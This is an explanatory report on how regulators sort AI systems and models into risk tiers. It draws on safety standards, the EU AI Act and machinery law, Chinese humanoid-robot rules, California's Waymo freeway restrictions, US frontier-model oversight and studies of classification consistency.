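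The alternative, a record of careful engineering, is no easier to supply. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the lines that stop the wheels and check the conditions that lead to them, but a model with billions of parameters has no such lines. The software's intended behavior is also hard to write down, because nobody can fully specify what a person crouching behind a pallet in a dark coat looks like to a camera. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

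Backups also protect less against model errors than against hardware faults. If a relay sticks in one robot, a second relay in that robot will probably still work, and the other robots are unaffected. But if a model misreads a scene, a second copy installed as a backup is liable to misread it too, as is every other robot with that model.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, in which something stops working as designed. But a car with no faults in its cameras or computers can still mistake a row of traffic cones for an open lane. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. Developers who follow it search for such situations and reduce the risk from them, but it doesn't provide a ready-made set of levels.

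### Grading AI by technology and by role

The standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed the mismatch in 2024 with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts AI in two ways. One is by how well engineers know how to make the technology safe:

- **Class I**: existing safety standards are sufficient. A small decision tree that an engineer can read from top to bottom might qualify.
- **Class II**: existing standards aren't sufficient, but engineers can name the properties the AI needs and have methods for achieving them, such as extra testing or monitoring while it runs.
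- **Class III**: nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

The other is by what the AI does. Applied to the warehouse, the roles look like this:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | Spots people in camera images and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but doesn't make its decisions | Warns staff that a sensor is getting dirty |
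| B1 | Helps engineers develop the safety system, and can make decisions in that work | Writes code for the stop function |
| B2 | Helps them develop it, but makes no decisions | Suggests test cases for engineers to choose from |
| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | Steers the robot, sometimes towards people |
| D | Outside the safety system and unable to affect it | Forecasts next week's orders |

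The class and level together determine how much evidence the manufacturer needs. AI at level D needs no safety evidence, whatever its class. Class III at level A1 is the worst combination, because people's safety would depend on a technology that nobody knows how to make reliable.

This way of grading AI in machines is more useful than a single scale. The same vision model could be graded A1 in a robot that relies on it to stop, and C in a robot with a separate sensor. The grade resembles the FDA's "model influence", which also falls when other evidence supports the decision.

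A large general-purpose model that steers a robot probably belongs in class III at present, or at best is a doubtful fit for class II. The boundary between the two classes depends on what engineers know, so an unchanged technique can move from class III to class II once someone works out how to test it. Assessors could easily disagree about whether that has happened.

The 2024 document is informative, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn the approach into requirements, with guidance and worked examples in separate parts.

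### A simple safety function around the model

Engineers usually handle this by leaving the model at level C and adding a simpler safety system around it. The warehouse robot might carry a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object, connected to a small controller that cuts power to the wheels and applies the brakes. The model plans the robot's route but cannot override the controller. The manufacturer certifies the scanner, controller and brakes to SIL 2 and doesn't have to prove anything comparable about the model.

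This works because the stop function needs only basic physics. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres a second, a worker walks towards it at 1.6, the electronics take 0.3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second. The scanner has to trigger the stop at this distance:

- during the reaction time, the two approach each other by (1.5 + 1.6) × 0.3 = 0.93 m
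- the robot needs one second to stop and travels 0.75 m in that time
- the worker walks another 1.6 m in the same second

The total is about 3.3 metres. At half the speed, it is about 1.7 metres. An inspector can check these figures with a tape measure and a stopwatch, and they remain valid after the supplier replaces the model. They would change only if the robot became faster, heavier or worse at braking.

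A regulator can encourage this design by basing the tier on the function that keeps people safe rather than on the most advanced software on board. The EU's definition of a safety component gives boiler manufacturers the same incentive to use a mechanical cut-off.

The design has limits. A scanner mounted at shin height can miss a load that sticks out above it, and it can't detect that the robot has fetched drain cleaner instead of drinking water. It may also stop the robot for every passing trolley, and a manager with orders to fill will be tempted to shrink the protected zone. An erratic model makes this worse by triggering more stops.

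The main limit of a simple safety function is that it needs a simple safe state, such as standing still for a warehouse robot. A car isn't safe if it stops in the fast lane, and an aircraft can't stop in flight, so for those machines somebody has to show that the complicated part of the system works.

### Machinery and aviation in EU law

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Hardly any of the Act applies to products in Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, and the requirements have to come through each sector's own law. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

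| Date | What changes for AI in machinery |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect and machinery leaves Section A |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive of 2006 |
| 2 August 2028 | Equivalent AI requirements must apply under the Machinery Regulation |

The European Commission has to write the equivalent requirements as delegated acts, which are secondary laws that take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The European Union regulation requires these acts to reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, along with its rules on quality management, stored logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The deadline is also the day the AI Act's own high-risk duties begin for the products that stayed in Section A, so machinery is not scheduled to get its requirements later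 than those products.

#### Duplication or a gap?

The argument for the move is that robot makers would otherwise have had to satisfy two overlapping laws. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. Without the change, the manufacturer might have had to assess the system under the AI Act and then the complete machine under machinery law.

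That overstates the saving somewhat. For Section A products, the AI Act already makes its technical requirements part of the assessment under the product law, so a manufacturer wouldn't necessarily have faced two separate procedures. It would still have had to follow two rulebooks and two sets of standards, which is a burden for a small firm. But legislators could have chosen a milder remedy by leaving machinery in Section A, where the same amendment lets the Commission switch off individual AI Act duties if the product law already gives equal protection.

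The opposite criticism is that machinery has left one set of rules before the other is ready. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an unofficial guide to the amendment, says the protection was moved, not dropped. That will be true once the delegated acts apply. The Commission was more than three months late with its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, and if it is late with these acts too, the AI Act's duties won't apply to machinery in the meantime.

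The warehouse robot would still be regulated during a delay. EUROGIP points out that the general health and safety requirements for machinery apply in any case, and that the new regulation also addresses software and autonomous systems. The manufacturer would have to make sure that the robot doesn't crush anyone, but it wouldn't have specific duties about training data or logs.

Under the AI Act, companies that use a high-risk system must have competent people oversee it, and employers must tell workers before they introduce it. The delegated acts don't have to reflect those duties, so a warehouse operator would have to follow ordinary workplace safety law instead, which might not require the same things. The AI Act's duties would still apply directly to any use of the robot that Annex III lists, such as assigning tasks by how fast people work.

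The class could also be narrower than it looks. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Most models stop learning before they go on sale, so a manufacturer could argue that they are no longer self-evolving. A camera that detects people would probably be covered anyway, because the regulation has a separate entry for protective devices of that kind. For other components, whether the AI requirements apply could depend on what "self-evolving" means.

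On balance, moving oversight of machinery to machinery inspectors seems defensible for physical safety, because they know far more about braking distances than an AI regulator would. The move's success depends heavily on the delegated acts, which nobody has seen.

#### Aviation

Aircraft were in Section B from the start, under the EU's civil aviation law and its safety agency, EASA. The amendment adds the same paragraph to seven articles of that law, requiring the Commission to take the AI Act's technical requirements "into account" when it makes detailed rules on AI safety components in aviation. This duty is weaker than the one for machinery, where the requirements must be reflected, and it has no deadline.

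The weaker wording is less worrying because aviation already has some of the strictest safety rules of any industry, including the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. EASA has also published guidance that sorts machine learning into three levels by how much authority it takes over from people. At level 1 it assists a pilot or engineer, at level 2 it works with them as a teammate, and at level 3 it acts largely by itself. As with controllability in cars, the level rises as people have less chance to step in.

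### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are still rare, but their numbers are growing fast. Rachman and colleagues report that manufacturers shipped about 2,500 in 2024 and may ship around 82,000 in 2026, while about five million conventional industrial robots are in use.

Two-legged robots are awkward to regulate because they have no simple safe state. A wheeled robot stops when its power is cut, but a two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. ISO's main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was written with arms bolted to the floor in mind. A separate standard for robots that have to keep balancing, ISO 25785-1, was in preparation by 2025. It concerns industrial workplaces, so it would not settle what a humanoid may do in a private home.

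China is moving faster and more broadly. In August 2026 its industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 humanoid robot standards by 2028. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), the plan includes standard methods for grading what the robots can do. These grades could eventually be the basis for tiers, but they wouldn't be enough by themselves, because a strong, clumsy robot can be more dangerous than a skilful one.

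On 2 December the ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids, including electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethics. The consultation, from 3 to 9 December, is at an early stage. As the state news agency's reporters 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, explain, the ministry is asking for comments on the plan to write the ethics standard, so there is no finished text yet. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, lists what it would require:

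- The robot makes clear that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- It doesn't encourage users to depend on it emotionally, and it has a single control that turns off its emotional mode.
- Users confirm intimate physical contact beforehand.
- It encrypts biometric data, deletes stored data within set periods, and has its data permanently erased when the owner scraps it.
- It carries a tamper-proof identifier, so that investigators can trace an incident to whoever is responsible.

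Few of these rules concern the kind of harm that integrity levels measure, which is based on failures per hour. If an elderly person stops seeing friends because a robot is always available, the robot may still be working exactly as designed. The ministry is sensible to treat this kind of harm separately from mechanical safety.

The robot's shape may not be the right criterion. The proposal targets humanoids in home care, elderly care, childcare and public services. A wheeled care robot with a screen for a face and the same model inside could encourage the same dependence but might fall outside the standard. A humanoid that only stacks boxes might have to include an unnecessary emotional off switch. A tier based on close contact with vulnerable people would fit the harm better. Separate guidelines from China's science ministry are closer to this. They cover intelligent robots in general and,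 according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), call for particular care with robots for children, the elderly and people with disabilities. They also say people should be able to take control of a robot and suspend or end what it is doing.

### Driverless cars: permission by operating conditions

The well-known automation levels for cars show how much of the driving the car does, not how dangerous it is, though they are easy to mistake for risk tiers. The engineering body SAE International defines them, from level 0, which means no automation, to level 5, where a car could drive itself anywhere. At level 2, partial automation, a driver must stay alert and ready to take over. Waymo's robotaxis operate at level 4, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions.

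California instead varies what it permits by stage and by conditions. Under rules approved in April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying to offer a service. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Fredly (2026) in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

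A 50,000-mile test can expose an unsafe car, but it is too short to show that a car is safe. If a car completes the test without injuring anyone, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its injury-crash rate is below 60 per million miles. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have a rate of about 3.8. A car with a rate sixteen times as high would still have about a 5% chance of passing.

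The operating conditions therefore matter more. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reports that Waymo's first Californian permit for driverless testing, in 2018, covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph. In November 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enlarged the area where the company could operate. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that its cars previously had to stay mainly within the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the Los Angeles city limits.

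Regulators can also narrow a permission they have already granted. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and that another appeared to try to get around a Highway Patrol vehicle holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action, which evidently hadn't worked. The ban stays in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

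Waymo extended its suspension of freeway rides to all five of the operating areas where it had offered them, out of 13 in total (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars may still use city streets (Inquisitr, 2026, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*).

On city streets, the company has a strong record. Its own figures and those of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compare its driverless cars with human drivers in the same places:

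| | Waymo | IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 | About 50 million, from 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes serious enough to report to the police | – | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | – |

The two estimates for injuries are almost the same, although the researchers cleaned and classified the crash reports themselves. The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

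Neither result contradicts the DMV. Waymo's figures for human drivers cover surface streets but not freeways, so the 82% is not evidence about freeways. The DMV acted on repeated incursions into places where people were working, without waiting for a crash rate, which makes sense when the next incursion could kill several workers. In the incident near Burlingame, three cars made the same mistake in the same place, which also illustrates the problem with shared models.

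Because California graded its permits by conditions, the DMV could withdraw permission for just the conditions where problems had arisen. An all-or-nothing permit would have forced it either to take comparatively safe cars off city streets or to leave road crews exposed. Regulators could treat the warehouse robot similarly, for example by letting it run at full speed in aisles closed to staff and at walking pace elsewhere.

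This approach needs good records for each condition, which are often missing. IIHS points out that US companies have to report crashes to the federal regulator but not the miles they drive. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but the other companies don't, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

A restriction also works better when the system can identify its boundary. Freeways are marked on a map, so the software can follow a freeway ban even if it can't reliably recognise construction zones, which were the actual hazard. A rule against entering construction zones would have achieved nothing, because the cars had already failed to recognise them or stay out of them. However, the freeway boundary doesn't quite match the danger. Waymo's cars lost access to hundreds of miles of freeway with no roadworks, and they can still meet a road crew on a city street.

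## Deciding what each tier requires

Once a regulator has sorted models and systems into tiers, it has to decide what companies in each tier must do and, separately, who checks that they have done it. For example, a regulator might require a warehouse robot to stop when someone comes close. It could then let the manufacturer confirm this itself, make the manufacturer pay a laboratory to confirm it, or require a government permit before the manufacturer can sell the robot.

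### From no duties to a ban

The options run roughly from lightest to heaviest:

| Duty | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only what ordinary law and the company's reputation already prevent | Everything else |
| Disclosure | Harm that people avoid once they know about it, such as being fooled by a deepfake | Harm to people who have no choice, such as an unconscious patient |
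| Documentation | Repeat failures, because investigators can trace the cause | The first failure |
| Self-assessment | Faults that a careful provider finds when it has to look | Faults that the provider would rather not find |
| Outside assessment | Faults that the provider missed or played down, if a good test exists | Faults that appear only in use |
| Prior approval | The sale of a product whose maker can't show that it is safe | Harm from copies already in circulation, or from uses the maker didn't mention |
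| Prohibition | Open sale and use by anyone who obeys the law | Use by people who ignore the law |

The order is only approximate, since documenting a large system can cost more than having a laboratory test a small one. A heavier duty is also not always safer. A ban on triage software would prevent all of the software's errors, but patients might die of heart attacks that nurses miss and the software would have spotted.

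Prior approval makes the biggest difference when nobody knows whether a product is safe. Under the lighter duties, a company can usually sell such a product until someone shows a problem, but under prior approval it must first show that the product is safe enough. This matters far more for a model that might help someone start an epidemic than for a letter-writing tool.

### Matching the duty to the path to harm

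A regulator can choose among these duties by listing the steps that lead to the harm and identifying who can interrupt each one. In the hospital, the triage tool ranks a patient too low, the nurse accepts the ranking, and the patient gets worse in the waiting room. The supplier can test the tool to reduce errors. The hospital can give the nurse time to question the ranking and have someone recheck waiting patients after twenty minutes. If both keep records, they can spot a pattern of errors and correct the software. Testing and monitoring work well here because everyone involved wants to prevent the harm.

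In the protein laboratory, a person who wants to cause harm first gets access to a model, then obtains a useful design, turns it into a physical substance and releases it. A test can show whether the model would help with the second step, but it doesn't block any of the steps. A warning label doesn't help either, and a detailed public report on the model's abilities might help the person choose which model to use. User checks, refusals and secure storage of the model help by limiting access, and screening DNA orders helps at a later step.

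Monitoring also has to fit the way harm could occur. A hospital monitors the tool's mistakes, while the host of a protein model has to monitor what its users ask for.

Some products need both kinds of duty. The manufacturer of a warehouse robot has to test its brakes and also secure its software, because an intruder who took control could drive the robot into people on purpose.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

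The EU AI Act's package for high-risk systems is mainly suited to accidents and unfair decisions. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the provider has to do the following before sale:

1. Identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them.
2. Use training and test data that represent the people concerned, and look for biases.
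3. Build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the system, overrule it and stop it safely.
4. Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, reliability and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions.
5. Write technical documentation and set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data and complaints.
6. Complete the conformity assessment, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, Europe's sign that a product meets its legal requirements.

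After selling the system, the provider must monitor its performance and report serious incidents. If the system does not comply with the rules, the provider must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The provider must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and its documentation for ten years. The hospital must follow the instructions, supply suitable data where it controls the input, and suspend the tool if it has reason to think that normal use is putting people at risk.

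These requirements cover every step leading to harm at the hospital, but they leave the hardest judgements to the provider, which sets the pass marks for its own tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so a shortage of nurses to check the rankings would largely fall outside them.

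For most of the uses listed in Annex III, nobody outside the company checks the system before sale. The Act's text on Springlex prescribes internal control, meaning self-assessment by the provider, for seven of the eight areas, all but biometrics. According to VDE, a German engineering association, providers of biometric systems can also assess themselves if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute, called common specifications. Recruitment software that rejects thousands of applicants is in the high tier but gets no outside assessment. The triage tool gets one if it is a medical device that requires one, because the European Union's 2026 amendment gives the product procedure priority when a system falls under both lists.

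Self-assessment is easier to defend for recruitment, where an employer can reconsider an applicant, than for triage, where a mistake can be fatal. It is still a weak safeguard against discrimination, because a provider can avoid paying to fix software that ranks older applicants too low by not checking carefully enough to find the problem before selling it.

### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

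Providers of general-purpose models have a separate set of duties, which began in August 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the basic duties. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two, unless the models pose systemic risk.

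For models with systemic risk, the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page adds four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them without undue delay
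- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks

This package deals with misuse better than the high-risk one. The cybersecurity duty in effect limits access, since a thief who copies the model can run it without the developer's filters or user checks. The duty to reduce risk is broad enough to include checks on users, and the Code of Practice suggests releasing a model in stages to vetted users as one possible measure. But the Act doesn't say when providers have to use such checks, and it doesn't require them to get permission before release. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can rely on the Code to show that they comply. Providers that don't rely on it have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

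### When a customer changes the purpose

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a company takes on a provider's duties when it turns a general chat system into a recruiting tool, even if it doesn't alter the technology. The company must then meet all the requirements above, from representative data to the CE mark.

The company can't do this alone, because it doesn't know how the developer trained the underlying model. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, under the 2026 amendment the original provider stops being responsible for that particular system but has to help the new provider. It must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. The amendment also made refusing to help punishable by a fine.

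The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers will probably do this, since it takes little effort. A customer that goes ahead anyway would have all of a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to meet them. Another paragraph requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model or components, and has no such opt-out. It isn't obvious how a court would reconcile the two paragraphs.

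It can also be unclear whether anyone has changed the purpose. Schnurr describes a personnel department that ranks applicants by hand but uses a general AI assistant to summarise their CVs and compare their skills. In another example, university teachers use an assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' work themselves. If such limited help counted as changing the purpose, thousands of employers and universities would become providers of high-risk systems. It might be better to ask whether the AI's output could change who gets the job or what grade a student receives. By that test, comparing applicants' skills looks riskier than drafting exam questions.

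AI agents are harder still, because an agent connected to a company's files might start comparing applicants without anyone choosing that purpose. Schnurr concludes that the rule, which depends on a deliberate decision, is poorly suited to such systems. It would make sense to give some responsibility to the agent's provider, who can at least block certain tasks by default.

Under the threshold described in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a customer who modifies the model itself becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A medical software firm that retrains it on a billion tokens of hospital records uses about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. The developer therefore remains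 the provider of the model, though the firm is still the provider of the triage system.

The compute threshold spares small firms from documenting a model they barely changed, but it is a poor test for misuse because removing a model's safeguards or adding data on human viruses can take very little computing. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The threshold is only a proxy for that. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines aren't binding and each case needs its own assessment.

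### When a weak duty makes a product less safe

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory, the mathematics of how people respond to one another's choices, to study a supply chain in which a developer builds a general model and a specialist adapts it. They find that a weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than having no requirement.

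In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer first brings the model up to a safety level of β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. Revenue equals β₁, because customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement is more expensive than the last. If the two split the revenue equally, their profits are:

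developer: ½β₁ − β₀²

specialist: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Without any rule, each company adds safety until another small improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. That happens at 0.25 for each, so the product reaches 0.5. The other rows show what happens when a regulator sets minimum levels:

| Minimum level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
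|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the second row, the developer knows that the specialist must reach a safety level of 0.49 whatever the developer does, so it does no safety work and saves the cost. The specialist does all the work because a tiny profit is better than leaving the market. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and with the weaker requirement of 0.38 it falls by almost a quarter.

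In the last row, safety doubles and both companies' profits rise. The companies couldn't reach this result through promises alone, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by keeping its promise. A rule that binds both companies solves this problem, which may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak requirement backfires. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety, and found both effects again. A requirement at or above the level the companies would have reached anyway can't backfire, but one that is too strict may drive them out of the market.

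The result depends on the assumptions that both companies know all the costs, everyone obeys the rules, one company's safety work can substitute for the other's, and the specialist can add safety but can't remove it. In practice, customers can strip out a model's safeguards. Most importantly, the developer must do some safety work voluntarily, since otherwise it has nothing to cut. That is plausible for a triage tool, because hospitals pay for accuracy, but less so for refusing dangerous biology questions, which few customers would pay extra for.

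The EU could meet these conditions if the triage tool's underlying model were below the threshold for systemic risk. The software firm would then have to meet safety requirements, while the developer would mostly have to provide documents and help. If the accuracy requirement were weak, the developer might leave the firm to deal with medical errors. Nobody can check yet whether this happens, because the high-risk duties haven't taken effect.

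### Why the high-risk duties are late

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties but left those for general-purpose models in place. The timetable is now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material; marking of AI output by generators that were on sale before August 2026 |
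| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

In the amendment's recitals, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for outside assessment. It concluded that starting on time would have raised costs too much.

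Standards matter because the Act's own requirements are vague. A provider that must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy needs guidance on how to measure accuracy and what evidence to keep. The delays to standards and national authorities also made each other worse. Without standards or common specifications, biometrics providers and some manufacturers cannot assess themselves, so more companies need an outside assessment. But with national authorities delayed, fewer bodies have permission to carry one out.

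The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC were originally supposed to deliver the standards by April 2025. In October 2025 they put the first draft, on quality management, out for public comment and adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. Even a finished standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring systems after sale, which would leave providers of Annex III systems only three months to use it.

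Schnurr reports that the Commission had wanted the duties to start when the standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates. Fixed dates let companies plan, and they prevent slow standards work from postponing the law indefinitely. But if the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between another delay and the costs they wanted to avoid.

The delay also affects products sold long after 2027. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A triage tool designed for private hospitals could stay exempt for as long as its design isn't significantly changed, which gives the supplier a reason not to improve it.

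#### What compliance costs

The Commission estimated the costs in the explanatory memorandum to its original 2021 proposal. For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, it expected meeting the requirements to cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000 and verification to cost another €3,000 to €7,500, a total of about 5% to 9% of the price. It expected users to spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where needed.

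These figures are old, and they are averages. A large medical software firm already has a quality management system and can add AI to it, while a start-up with one product has to create everything from scratch. The European Union tried to reduce this difference by letting smaller companies use simpler documentation and, in many cases, a simpler quality management system. The estimate for oversight seems low for a busy hospital, where €8,000 wouldn't pay for one full-time nurse.

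#### Did the delay change anything?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed those demands without making them reasonable.

The amendment left the core requirements on risk management, logs, human oversight and accuracy almost word for word as they were, but it also moved machinery to its own law, narrowed the definition of a safety component and added new bans. People who thought the core requirements were too strict may object that they didn't change. Someone worried about unsafe triage tools could equally object that patients now have to wait longer for the same protection.

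### The United States: disclosure laws and unofficial approval

American states have mostly chosen fairly light duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new one. The largest developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to ask permission before releasing a model.

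Such laws can embarrass a careless company and help the authorities notice a problem that might recur, but they can do little about the first catastrophe, the event they are mainly meant to address.

The federal government has gone further, without a law that sets out tiers. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which weren't available again until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

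Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The argument is persuasive, because a company that has seen the government pull a competitor's models is unlikely to treat a request for early access as optional. But the system lacks the features that make licensing predictable, such as published criteria, a decision deadline and a clear route of appeal. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers therefore can't work out in advance which models the government will object to, and the public can't tell whether it is stopping the dangerous ones.

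The EU has published hundreds of pages of duties but doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The United States has far fewer written duties, yet its government has already taken two models off the market.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would make it much harder for the government to block a model. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. The government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Outside evaluators wouldn't need a licence, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require one for the body that assesses the largest developers. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates considered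 the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

A court hearing would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, and after June Anthropic's desire for one is understandable. But the word "imminent" is a problem. Suppose tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of a person who intends to try. The harm would be catastrophic, yet the government could hardly prove that it was about to happen. By the time it could, the person might already have the instructions, and a court order can't take those back. This standard would suit a danger that builds up visibly, such as a cyberattack in progress. For biological misuse, a court could instead ask whether the model has the dangerous capability and whether the developer limits access well enough.

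## Checking classifications and revising the tiers

A tier protects people only if different assessors would put the same system in it and someone reclassifies the system when the facts change. Most of the evidence on consistency concerns the EU AI Act, because researchers began sorting products into its classes before it became law.

### Do assessors agree?

In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, the German initiative appliedAI (2023) used drafts of the Act to sort 106 AI systems for business functions such as marketing and accounting. It put 19 in the high-risk class and 44 in the low-risk class, and thought one might be illegal. It couldn't place the other 42, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Much of the doubt came from a few phrases, such as whether software that recommends a task to a worker "allocates" it, or whether an AI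 is a "safety component" if a backup would prevent harm when the AI fails.

A larger study followed under the final Act, though before the 2026 amendment. For appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), researchers collected product descriptions from the websites of 628 German AI start-ups. Five language models voted on the class of each use, and two human reviewers checked every result. The reviewers couldn't classify 69 start-ups, or 11%. The table shows the other 559, each counted by its riskiest use:

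| Final class after human review | Models voted high-risk | Models voted transparency duties | Models voted low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk (142) | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties (147) | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk (270) | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The models' vote matched the final class for 89.6% of these start-ups. Most of the errors overstated the risk. The models put 197 start-ups in the high-risk class, and the reviewers moved 55 of them, more than a quarter, to a lower class. The reviewers never moved a start-up into the high-risk class. The models may have missed no high-risk start-ups, or the reviewers may have overlooked dangers the models left out because they started from the models' answers. The institute doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed before they discussed a case, which would be a better measure of consistency.

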